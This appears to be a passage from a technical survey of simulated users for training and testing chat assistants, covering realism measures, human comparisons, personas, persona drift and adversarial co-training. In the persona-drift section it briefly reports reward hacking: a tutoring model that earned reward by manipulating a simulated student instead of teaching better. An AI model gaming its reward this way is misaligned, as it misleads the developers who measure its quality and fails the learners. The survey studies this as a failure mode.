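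A stricter condition requires the same match separately among the customers who eventually bought ($y = 1$) and those who did not ($y = 0$):

$$\Phi(\hat{u} \mid h, y) \stackrel{d}{=} \Phi(u \mid h, y).$$

Suppose half of all customers eventually buy, and that after hearing the price, 80 percent of these buyers and 20 percent of the others sound ready to buy. Half of all customers then sound ready. A simulator in which half of *each* group sounds ready matches this total, but a sales assistant cannot learn from it which customers to treat differently. The outcome $y$ is used here only to sort recorded conversations for comparison. Giving it to the simulator would introduce the look-ahead bias that Tennenholtz and colleagues describe.

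*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) applies a conditional test to disagreement by comparing how real and simulated users reply, after the same real exchanges, when the assistant disagrees with them. Its review of earlier work suggests that the replies may differ partly because simulated people know too much. Simulated participants in experiments answer questions more accurately than people do, and simulated pupils have trouble pretending not to know things. In the antibiotics case, the model playing the patient knows that the assistant is right, so it may give in sooner than a real patient would.

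Simulated users that imitate style better do not reliably behave more realistically. *UXBench Pro* (2026) gave 12 chat models samples of users' own messages to imitate. For 11 of them, the simulated conversations became closer in meaning to the real ones, but the way the simulated users gave feedback did not improve consistently. GPT-5.2 exceeded real users' rate of repetition by 0.19 on one measure and 0.18 on another. Claude Opus 4.8 came within 0.01 of the real rate on both, although its style was only moderately similar to that of real users.

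### Training assistants on different simulators

Suh and colleagues measured usefulness directly, by having people compare the assistants they had trained on different simulators. In the main experiment, the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, was behind all four simulators:

- **Basic role-play.** The model receives an intent and instructions to act as a user who makes mistakes and saves effort. It writes every message.
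- **Role-play with real openings.** The first message comes from a real WildChat user, and the same instructions govern the rest.
- **Role-play with personas.** The opening is again real, and the instructions also include a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience or careless typing.
- **Learned.** The opening is real, and the model writes the rest after fine-tuning on WildChat users' messages.

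Every assistant started as the same three-billion-parameter chat model and had the same judges and rubric, which covered fit with the user's intent, usefulness and clarity. Differences between the finished assistants should therefore come from the simulators, or from chance, since each simulator trained only one assistant of this size.

For the human study, Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people online and assigned each a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Participants chose their own subject from a list and answered a few questions about it, so that they would have something like a real purpose. They then spent at least five turns with two unnamed assistants at once. At every turn they read two replies side by side, chose one and explained the choice, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants. A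 tie counts as half a win in these results:

| Comparison | First assistant's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on learned simulator vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained on learned simulator vs. trained on basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
| Trained on basic role-play vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

For people, the assistant trained on basic role-play was not detectably different from the untrained one (the chat model before any training on simulated conversations), although the training had raised its score with its own simulator by 20 points out of 100. Participants often described the assistant trained on the learned simulator as personal and attentive to context, but some found its replies too long or too literary when they wanted something brief. They liked the role-play-trained assistant's thoroughness but complained that it was stiff and relied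 on bullet points.

These percentages compare replies within a shared conversation. They do not show how a whole conversation with either assistant would have gone, because the conversation continued from whichever reply the participant chose, and each assistant often had to build on the other's replies. The learned simulator also began with real opening messages, while basic role-play did not, so the human study cannot separate the benefits of fine-tuning and real openings.

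WildBench can distinguish between them, though it relies on language models as judges. It contains 1,024 real conversations, each with a checklist of about 11 requirements for the assistant's next reply. Three models that were not used in the training voted on whether a reply met each requirement, and the assistant whose replies met more requirements won.

| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained | Win rate of learned-simulator assistant against this one |
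|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – | 68.4% |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% | 63.9% |
| Role-play with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| Role-play with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% | 58.5% |
| Learned | 61.5% | 68.4% | – |

The margins of error on the win rates are just under three points. Real openings explain part of the advantage, but the assistant trained on the learned simulator still won 60 percent of its comparisons with the one trained on role-played users with real openings. Adding personas helped little, as the persona-trained assistant beat the one trained with real openings alone 51.0 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from even. Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment with an assistant half the size and found the same ranking.

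The advantage over basic role-play depended on the task. The assistant trained with the learned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing and 10.2 more in editing, but the two assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. The human study covered only writing, where the WildBench differences were largest, so people might notice less improvement on other tasks. All the conversations were in English, and both sizes of assistant were small. A much larger assistant may already handle realistic users well and therefore gain less.

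### Text measures and usefulness

A study with hundreds of participants is too expensive to repeat for every new simulator, so Suh and colleagues looked for a cheap measure that would predict a simulator's usefulness. They replayed WildBench conversations up to each user message after the first, had every simulator write that message, and compared the simulated message with the real one in nine ways.

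Three measures ranked the simulators in broadly the same order as their assistants' performance did: closeness in meaning to the real message, the distribution of message lengths, and the F1 score for ending the conversation at the right point. Average word length and use of capitals did not. The learned simulator was also closer to people in its punctuation, typing errors, and mix of positive and negative sentiment.

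This is weak evidence for any particular measure, because with nine measures and only a handful of simulators, a good result could be a coincidence. Measures that start at the second message also cannot distinguish basic role-play from role-play with real openings, because both use the same model and instructions from that point on. Yet the assistant trained with real openings did better on WildBench. Suh and colleagues advise against using any single text measure as a proxy for usefulness.

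### Simulated customers beside human ones

The most detailed comparisons with people come from τ-bench, a test in which an assistant with access to a shop's or an airline's database serves a simulated customer. A program then checks whether the database ended in the right state. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, gave 18 of the retail tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with GPT-4o as the assistant. Both studies tested GPT-4o as a simulated customer:

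| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o as customer | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite wording | 19.9% | 39.2% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Proposing a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | Zhou and colleagues |
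| Asking a question | 9.8% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |

One of Zhou and colleagues' examples, in which a customer wants to return an air purifier, shows how these habits make the assistant's job easier. The human user gives a name and postcode with no other words, has to repeat them after an error, is unsure which order it was, and needs eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gives the same details in full sentences, confirms the order and the refund method in one message, and finishes in three turns.

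Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements in an index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, they compare the simulator's average $M$ with the human average $H$ by

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100,$$

which is 100 when the two are equal. GPT-4o's politeness, at 49.0 percent against 15.3, scores about 48. The index averages four groups of such scores (style, information, clarification and reaction to errors) with two others, one for how closely the assistant's success rates match those with people and one for how closely the simulator's ratings of the assistant do. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Since the behavioural scores compare only averages, a simulator whose customers were all moderately polite could score as well as one with the human mixture of polite and curt.

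The assistant completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. A program checked whether each task was completed, but participants thought the assistant had succeeded in 70.6 percent of the conversations that the program marked as failures. The inflated rates therefore show that the program's criterion is easier to meet with simulated customers, which may not mean that those customers are easier to satisfy.

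Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often GPT-4o succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. The simulated average was 50 percent by design, and the average with American participants was close, at 45.2 percent. The gaps at individual levels were larger, averaging 15.1 percentage points. Tasks with a success rate of zero in simulation had a rate of 30.8 percent with people, while those with a rate of 60 percent in simulation had a rate of only 39.0 percent with people.

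Part of the gap on the hardest tasks could be due to chance. A task with a true success rate of 20 percent will still produce five failures in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the "never" group were probably not that hard. Chance cannot easily explain the drop from 60 to 39 percent. Zhou and colleagues also found this kind of overestimate.

A simulator can also represent one group of users fairly well and another badly. The error was 11.7 points for white American speakers of standard English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The assistant succeeded less often with the second group (39.4 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent for the first).

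Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones to see who was responsible. They blamed the customer alone for 62 percent of the failures with people but only 40 percent of those with simulated customers. People misunderstood the task or followed only part of it, while simulated customers followed their instructions more closely. A developer who studied only simulated failures would see too many of the assistant's errors and too few of the customer misunderstandings that it needs to repair.

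*MIMESIS* reports an even larger gap with a newer assistant, GPT-5.5, which succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and 82.4 to 84.4 percent of the time with three leading commercial models playing the customers. The human figure matches the one Zhou and colleagues obtained with GPT-5.2. If the figure comes from their data, some of the gap reflects a better assistant rather than easier customers.

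In both human studies, as in Suh and colleagues' work, ordinary chat models were overly cooperative as simulated users. The results for learned simulators are less consistent. UserLM, which was trained on WildChat, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below most of the chat models. It gave nearly twice as many order numbers and similar identifiers per message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Suh and colleagues had expected a simulator trained on WildChat to struggle with τ-bench, because WildChat users rarely have to follow a page of instructions about an order. Simulators built for a wider range of tasks did better in the *MIMESIS* comparison. With each of them, the assistant's success rate was within 10.3 points of its rate with human users, while the gap was at least 14.9 points for every model that hadn't been trained to simulate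 users.

The people in these studies were also playing a role, with no real air purifier to return. Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role well. Customers with their own money at stake may be less patient. If so, the true gap would be larger.

### Does a stronger model make a more realistic user?

Most of the evidence suggests that using a more capable model to role-play the user does not produce a better assistant. Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the persona simulator with two newer, more capable ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The resulting assistants beat the untrained one on WildBench 60.0 and 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 61.3 percent for the assistant trained with the original simulator. They conclude that size made no significant difference. Their table has one small exception, since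 the assistant trained with the 32-billion model beat the one trained with the newer 14-billion model 53.3 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 2.7 points.

Zhou and colleagues compared their index with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. Better-rated models simulated customers more faithfully within OpenAI's GPT series, but not reliably in other families. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, ahead of the more capable GPT-5 at 72.4. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini, another strong model, to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks. It became less polite, as intended, but it also expressed uncertainty too often and showed less emotion than before.

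*Back in Style* (2026) found that how well a model followed a persona's way of speaking depended more on the model's family than on its strength. A more carefully designed persona description had the most effect on GPT-5-mini and little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Simulators that followthe description well did not always sound natural.

A model can also be too weak to simulate a customer well. In the *MIMESIS* comparison, untrained Qwen models of four and nine billion parameters lowered the assistant's success rate by 16.0 and 14.9 points relative to its rate with human customers, while the leading commercial models raised it by about 20. A simulated customer has to be capable enough to keep track of its task, but capability beyond that seems to make it easier to serve than a person. Larger models can also be much more expensive. Gul and colleagues estimate that 100 valid conversations cost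 \$205.20 with GPT-5.6-Sol and \$0.11 with their own small simulator, mainly because the larger model costs more to run and few of its conversations are valid.

Learned simulators did benefit from size. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the same WildChat messages, and the assistants trained with them beat the untrained one 67.9, 68.4 and 75.0 percent of the time. Nearly all of the gain came between 14 and 32 billion parameters. The simulators' perplexity on held-out users' messages improved mostly between 7 and 14 billion, from 4.85 to 4.22, and then only to 4.01. A developer who chose a simulator by perplexity alone might have stopped at 14 billion parameters and missed most of the benefit.

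## Personas and diversity

Adding personas to a role-played simulator made almost no difference to the assistants that Suh and colleagues trained. Their personas described only the user's manner, such as impatience. A persona can also cover the user's background, knowledge and goal, and how readily the user reveals things. A developer might write these two for the antibiotics case:

| | Retired user | Busy parent |
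|---|---|---|
| Background | Lives alone | Has two children, is on a lunch break |
| Knowledge | Believes antibiotics cured last winter's cold | Had a positive strep test this morning, doesn't see that it matters |
| Goal | Avoid seeing a doctor | Find out what to take today |
| Manner of speaking | Full, friendly sentences | Fragments without punctuation |
| Patience | Will talk at length | Leaves after two unhelpful replies |
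| Readiness to disclose | Volunteers everything | Answers only direct questions |

Both users ask about the leftover pills, and the assistant correctly tells both that antibiotics do nothing for a cold. The retired user might reply, "They cleared it up in three days last winter, so I'd rather just take them." The parent might reply, "ok so what do i take". If the assistant then recommends rest and fluids, the parent leaves with an untreated strep infection. If it asks about other symptoms or recent tests, the parent reveals the strep test result and criterion 3 applies. The best reply therefore depends on the parent's reluctance to volunteer facts, but not on the missing punctuation.

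### Persona collections and stereotypes

For large training runs, developers can use ready-made collections. Tencent AI Lab's *Persona Hub* (2024) contains a billion personas compiled automatically from web data. *PersonaFactory* (2026) offers 743,010 profiles from 177 countries, selected by a judge model and a near-duplicate filter. *DeepPersona* focuses on depth instead, with hundreds of attributes and about a megabyte of text per persona, as much as a long novel.

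Personas generated by language models tend to be similar. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reports that generated populations lean heavily toward young, educated, white, Western and heterosexual people with progressive views. According to *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), simulated opinions become more skewed as a model writes more of the persona. In a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election, one type of generated persona produced a Democratic sweep, although the Republican candidate won the actual election. These studies examined the personas' demographics and opinions, so they do not show how much the skew harms an assistant trained on them.

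Simulated users can lack diversity even when the collection of personas is balanced, because the simulator may ignore parts of a persona's description. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models personas with 26 attributes and asked for self-introductions. On average, the introductions mentioned gender 89 percent of the time and country 86 percent, but age only 30 percent and social class 23 percent.

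### Descriptions, wording and consequences

A set of personas can be diverse in its descriptions, in the wording of the messages it produces, or in its consequences for the assistant. To see why consequences matter, consider the three assistants from the earlier example, whose average scores depend on the users they meet:

| Simulated users | Gives way to any objection | Never gives way | Gives way only to evidence |
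|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 personas who all accept the answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half accept, half insist | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A third each accept, insist or report the test | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Training on the thousand agreeable personas cannot favour one assistant over another, even though the personas may differ in age, job and spelling. Three personas who behave differently are enough to identify the best assistant.

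Developers can measure the diversity of persona descriptions by counting attributes or near-duplicates. By such measures, *DeepPersona* covers 32 percent more attributes than earlier work, and its profiles are 44 percent more distinctive. Researchers measure the diversity of wording by counting distinct words and repeated phrases. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) found in *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* that prompts generated from personas were less varied than prompts people had written. Personas made models' responses more varied, but detailed descriptions helped little more than brief ones.

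Detail may even make personas more alike. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activations as it answered the same questions under different personas. The average distance between personas was 14.38 when the descriptions gave only age and gender, and fell below 6 for the most detailed descriptions. Distances between activations need not correspond to differences in behaviour, but the simpler personas also did better at predicting people's responses in marketing tasks. Age-and-gender personas were right 61.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.7 percent for detailed customer profiles that a model had generated.

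Measuring consequences requires whole conversations. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reduces each one to 19 numbers, including message length, how often the user pushes back, and how much identifying information comes in the first message. Let $F$ be the simulated conversations for a task, $H$ the real ones, and $d$ the average distance between two real ones. Coverage is

$$\max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{1}{2d}\left(\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\min_{f \in F}\lVert h-f\rVert + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\min_{h \in H}\lVert f-h\rVert\right)\right\}.$$

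The first sum grows when some real users have no close simulated counterpart, and the second grows when simulated users resemble no real user. On WildChat tasks, ten personas that a model wrote in a single response scored 0.00, while groups of ten real users scored 0.70. The study's own method, which scored 0.53, has a language model repeatedly rewrite a persona-generating program and keeps the versions whose conversations look human and cover the range of real conversations. The successful programs gave concrete instructions, such as answering only one requested detail at a time, instead of life stories.

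The 19 numbers are still a proxy, since they come from word patterns and simple counts. A developer can test a persona set's effects more directly by running assistants with known faults against it, as in the table above, and checking whether the assistants' scores differ.

### Matching frequencies or covering the range

A persona set is representative if each kind of user appears about as often as in reality, and it has good coverage if every kind appears at all. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persona Generators* that stress tests need coverage because rare users can cause the worst failures. The same concern applies to training. If personas were representative in a run as large as Suh and colleagues', a kind of user who makes up one in a thousand would appear at only about 19 of the 19,200 starting points.

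Giving every kind of user an equal share overrepresents rare users. If one of ten equally common personas conceals a strep test, the assistant may learn to question everyone with a cold at length. A developer who knows the real frequencies can correct for this by weighting each persona's results by its share of real users divided by its share of the set. A persona that represents one in a thousand real users but makes up a tenth of the set gets a weight of 0.01. These weights give a fair estimate of average performance, but using them in training would largely undo the extra emphasis on rare users.

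Paglieri and colleagues also evolved a persona-generating program, aiming for wide coverage. They compared the questionnaire answers of 100 of its personas with those of 1,000 people on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. The personas covered 62.9 percent of the human range, compared with 51.5 percent for Nemotron Personas, a collection based on US demographic statistics. They also matched the human frequencies better. The researchers conclude that wide coverage does not conflict with matching human frequencies, but their result shows this only where the alternatives are so narrow that any widening brings them closer to reality. The alternatives were certainly narrow in conversation, where their characters stayed polite and collaborative even after a distracted driver had badly damaged their car.

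High coverage does not guarantee that simulated people are as diverse as real ones. Xiao and colleagues compared 1,144 simulated people with 2,058 real ones on a 44-question personality test, counting a real person as covered if a simulated one gave sufficiently similar answers. The best model covered 80 percent of the real people, but its answers varied along only about half as many independent dimensions as theirs. Another model's answers varied more than the real people's but covered only 6 percent of them. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely improved coverage.

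The models that followed their personas most faithfully also exaggerated them. Xiao and colleagues compared personas assigned high and low levels of a trait using Cohen's $d$, the difference between the group averages divided by the spread within groups. It exceeded 6 for every highly faithful model and reached 13.7 for one. They contrast this with typical human group differences of 0.1 to 0.5, but those groups were not chosen for having high or low levels of the trait. The top and bottom thirds of a population differ by about 4 on a normally distributed trait, so the models still exaggerate, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

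*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) attributes much of this uniformity to the training that turns a model into an assistant, and favours base models for simulation. Xiao and colleagues tested no base models, reasoning that they cannot reliably follow a persona from a prompt alone.

### Persona drift

A simulated user may fall out of character partway through a conversation, which researchers call persona drift. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated patients with depression who are "instantly cured" after a few turns. Drift can corrupt training. In earlier work the paper cites, a tutoring model could earn reward without teaching better by talking a simulated student into a different learning style that was easier to teach.

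Abdulhai and colleagues measure consistency in three ways. Let $P$ be the persona, $u_1, \ldots, u_T$ the simulated user's messages, and $J(x, y)$ a judge's verdict, which is 1 if $y$ is consistent with $x$ and 0 otherwise. Prompt-to-line consistency compares each message with the persona, and line-to-line consistency compares it with every earlier message:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, u_t), \qquad C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t} J(u_i, u_t).$$

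Because of the minimum, a single contradiction fails a message. If the retired user claims never to have taken antibiotics, she contradicts her persona. If she says she has no pets after mentioning a cat, she contradicts her earlier message, even though the persona doesn't mention pets.

The last measure, Q&A consistency, uses $K$ questions about the persona, such as whether the user wants to avoid doctors. With $b_k$ as the answer the persona implies and $\hat{b}_{t,k}$ as the answer the conversation implies up to turn $t$,

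$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(b_k, \hat{b}_{t,k}).$$

This can detect a gradual change of attitude even if no single message is an obvious contradiction.

They then trained an eight-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with prompt-to-line consistency as the reward, to play a mental-health patient, a student and a partner in casual chat. The abstract reports that inconsistency fell by over 55 percent. The detailed results give increases in the consistency score of 58.5 percent for the chat partner, 37.6 percent for the patient and 20.6 percent for the student, which are not directly comparable with the abstract's figure. If the untrained model's scores from an earlier test in the same paper apply, the chat partner's consistency rose from 0.62 to about 0.98, so its inconsistency fell by about 95 percent. The patient's consistency rose from 0.66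 to about 0.90, so its inconsistency fell by about 70 percent.

A language model judged these gains, and people checked only ten dialogues from the trained simulators. The judge agreed with people about four times in five overall, but only half the time on Q&A consistency in casual chat.

Perfect consistency would not be realistic either. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalize justified changes of mind. Tennenholtz and colleagues found that real users' messages matched their own profiles less closely than a chat model's did. If the retired user's persona included the line "insists on taking the pills", a highly consistent simulator would keep insisting however well the assistant explained. Limiting the persona to facts settled before the conversation helps with this problem as well as with look-ahead bias.

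### Does variety transfer to real users?

The usual argument for varied personas comes from robotics. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network only on crude simulated images to locate simple objects on a table. They randomized the textures, lights, camera positions and surrounding objects, reasoning that with enough variety in training, the real world would look like one more variation. On real photographs, the network's error averaged about 1.5 centimetres.

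The argument depends on three premises:

1. The training range includes real conditions. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) writes this as $P_{\text{DR}}(\phi_{\text{real}}) > 0$, where $\phi$ stands for the settings of the environment and $P_{\text{DR}}$ is the distribution they come from in training.
2. The varied properties do not affect the right answer, so the model can learn to ignore them. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives the example of an object's texture, which is irrelevant to its position.
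3. The model can still work out the right answer under every variation.

Real users differ, so the simulated users in training have to include every kind of person the assistant will meet. The coverage results above suggest that prompted personas often fall short of this. Typing errors don't change what the assistant should do, but a user's knowledge, patience and willingness to share information do, so the assistant has to notice these differences and adapt. Varying these traits in training helps only if the conversation contains clues to them and the reward depends on a suitable response.

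Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, tested variation that removes information. They replaced sentences in a simulated customer's replies with a marker for inaudible speech, without changing the customer's goal or knowledge. These are success rates for a four-billion-parameter assistant on shop tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench:

| Training | Tested with complete replies | Tested with 40% of sentences masked |
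|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 32.0% |
| Complete replies | 53.9% | 41.2% |
| 20% masked | 45.1% | 40.2% |
| 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% |

Training with masked replies did not help with masked customers and made the assistant worse with ordinary ones. On a second benchmark, differences with masked customers were within the variation between repeated runs. Prompting the assistant to ask more questions did not help either. Bao and colleagues got better results by crediting individual turns, comparing turns from different conversations that had reached a similar situation. For a two-billion-parameter assistant trained on masked replies after some supervised training, this raised success with masked customers from 72.0 to 76.8 percent on the second benchmark. Variety may therefore be wasted if the reward does not identify which replies handled it well.

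Tobin and colleagues' experiment supports the objection that variation has to be of the right kind. Their network's performance depended at least somewhat on varied textures, camera positions and surrounding objects, but adding random noise to the images made no difference. Names and hobbies in a persona may be no more useful than that noise. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* notes that developers generally cannot tell in advance which variations will work, and that they adjust them according to real-world performance. Measuring an assistant's real-world performance means testing it with people.

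Training on varied conditions can sometimes help a model handle conditions it has not seen. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small tool-using model on misspelled requests, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions. This closed about 27 percent of the gap caused by runtime errors, such as timeouts, that were absent from its training. The experiment did not vary users' personalities or behaviour in conversation.

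Few studies vary the personas and then measure the effect on the trained assistant. Training on conversations from *PersonaForge* (2026), whose personas follow statistics from real users, raised one model's overall score by 4.1 percent and another's by 15.7 percent. The test came from the same framework, and the gains reflect the whole dataset, not only the variety of its personas.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* isolates the effect of variety better and includes a test with people. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a 31-billion-parameter model on equal numbers of successful customer-service conversations. The first copy's conversations all came from the default simulator, while the second's also included some with the evolved personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the second copy completed 36.4 percent of tasks and the first 29.5 percent. The abstract's figure of 23 percent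 is the relative gain. The rate of unwanted actions was 10.2 percent for the second copy and 18.6 percent for the first. If the chats were divided about evenly, the margin of error on the difference in success is roughly 12 points, so the 6.9-point gain could be due to chance. Comparing the copies within each task showed a larger effect, with about double the odds of success. The interface offered participants optional cards suggesting what to ask for and how to behave, so their behaviour was not entirely spontaneous.

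## Uncooperative and adversarial simulated users

Some of the personas described so far push back, hold things back or lose patience. Researchers often call such users adversarial, but they use the same word for three other arrangements, and each suits different rubric criteria:

| Arrangement | In the antibiotics case | Criteria it can test |
|---|---|---|
| A difficult but sincere user, who has a legitimate goal | Insists on the old pills, or mentions the strep test only when asked | Holding to a correct answer (criterion 2), changing it for evidence (criterion 3), asking useful questions |
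| A rule-testing user, who wants something the rules forbid | Wants antibiotics without a prescription | Declining, while still helping with the illness |
| A simulator trained to lower the assistant's score | Writes whatever the current assistant handles worst | Any criterion the assistant still fails, if the messages stay plausible |
| Adversarial training for realism, in which the simulator tries to fool a discriminator | Accepts, insists or reports the test, as real users do | All criteria, in roughly realistic proportions |

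A simulator trained to lower scores can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Training for realism does not necessarily make simulated users hostile. Zhu and colleagues found more negative and resistant behaviour in their fine-tuned and refined simulators than in prompted chat models, but only because real users of the mental-health chatbot behave that way.

### Writing difficulty into a simulated user

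Telling a chat model to act as an uncooperative user has little effect. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1-mini as a booking assistant. It completed 93.5 percent of tasks with a cooperative simulated user, and an average of 88.3 percent when the user's prompt described two uncooperative behaviours at once. With a simulator that used separate modules to produce the same behaviours, success fell from 92.7 to 80.9 percent. Nine annotators judged the second simulator more realistic in about 70 percent of comparisons.

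The training that makes chat models helpful also makes them accommodating when they simulate users. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) calls this "benevolence bias" and adds that ordinary sampling favours the most probable replies, which are usually cooperative.

Shim and colleagues start from a cooperative user and divide its goal into pieces of information. A tracker records which pieces the user has conveyed, and the user must convey them all before leaving. A failed task therefore reflects how the assistant handled the user, not a missing fact. Other modules then add four behaviours:

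- **Unavailable requests.** A model extends the goal with three things the assistant's tools cannot do, such as reserving a window seat when the booking system has no seat selection.
- **Digressions.** The user adds remarks based on a random persona's interests, and complains if the assistant ignores them.
- **Impatience.** The user may become angry when the assistant reports a failure, or when it has all the information and still hasn't finished. The probability rises with each such event, and after the first outburst the user stays cynical.
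- **Incomplete messages.** A model shortens the message to a few words, or a program cuts it off partway. The tracker marks anything lost as unsent, so the user conveys it later.

Digressions lowered success the most, by an average of 29 percent relative to cooperative users across five assistants and two benchmarks. Impatient users made all five assistants apologise much more often, which used up some of the 30 steps allowed for each task.

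The impatience rule depends on what the assistant does, so a competent assistant can avoid the outburst. A developer can specify mistaken beliefs, changes of mind and insistence the same way, with a starting state and a rule for leaving it. The retired user might start sure that the old pills work, and give up that belief if the assistant explains that colds clear up without treatment. An insistent user might object twice and then accept a clear explanation. A fixed outcome such as "never accepts the answer" would bring back look-ahead bias.

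When a simulated user withholds information, grading the assistant requires a more careful criterion than whether it asks questions. Bao and colleagues masked sentences in a simulated customer's replies, then replayed 150 conversations from points where the mask seemed to have hidden a detail the task needed. Restoring the original reply raised the success rate by 11 percentage points. A single request to repeat the message recovered 41 percent of that gain, or 25 percent in the 105 cases that remained after an audit. Asking after every masked message recovered only 12 percent. A rubric that rewards every clarifying question could therefore teach the assistant to ask too many.

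### Training the user and the assistant against each other

A simulated user with fixed behaviour becomes less useful for training once the assistant has learned to handle it. In co-training, the user also learns, and earns reward when the assistant does worse. Without another constraint, such a user can maximise its reward by rejecting everything or writing nonsense.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, add a reward for rational behaviour. Their assistants try to persuade people to donate to charity, comfort them or negotiate a price. A separate model estimates the user's beliefs, desires and intentions after each exchange. If $\Delta s_t$ is the user's movement toward the assistant's goal at turn $t$, the user's reward is

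$$r_t = -w_1\,\Delta s_t + w_2\,q_t,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights and $q_t$ is 1 if a judge considers the reply rational in the user's current state, −1 if not, and 0 if the judge gives no usable verdict. Human annotators agreed with this judge on 91.8 percent of 425 turns. A further penalty keeps the user close to the model it started as, which had learned to imitate recorded dialogues.

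On the charity task, the four-billion-parameter assistant trained this way succeeded with 78.8 percent of resistant users, versus 61.6 percent for a version trained without self-play. It also did better with milder users and had the best average and worst-case results across three simulators. But it is not clear that either baseline in the study involved training the same assistant against a mild, unchanging user, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the users' resistance.

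The judge's ratings also showed how much easy users can inflate results. With the milder charity users, the assistant succeeded 85.9 percent of the time, but only 55.6 percent of conversations both succeeded and met the threshold for rational user behaviour. In price negotiation, the seller trained to resist was easier for the assistant than the seller that only imitated recorded dialogues, so a reward for resistance evidently does not guarantee a harder user.

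*EAU* (2026) describes a form of co-training without opposed rewards. A supervising model reads the training conversations and statistics, then revises the simulated user and the environment. The method addresses faults such as a simulated user leaking answers or departing from its instructions. Rewarding the simulated user for making the assistant fail would not necessarily correct these faults.

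### The health-coaching study

In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a coach and a simulated client for motivational interviewing, in which the coach draws out the client's own reasons for changing a habit rather than arguing for the change. The coach and client were separately trained versions of the same 32-billion-parameter model. Both first learned from 3,000 conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both parts.

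They then trained for 13 rounds, with three trees of conversations in each round. Every tree starts with three ordinary exchanges. The coach writes three alternative replies at its fourth turn, and the client answers each in three ways. The same branching happens at the coach's sixth turn, which produces 81 conversations per tree that share their earlier parts. A judge model scores each coach message from 1 to 5 on three skills: drawing out reasons for change, responding to reasons against it, and empathy.

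Each message $n$ then receives a value for each skill $d$, which includes the quality of what follows:

$$Q_d(n) = r_d(n) + \gamma\,\frac{1}{|C(n)|}\sum_{n' \in C(n)} Q_d(n').$$

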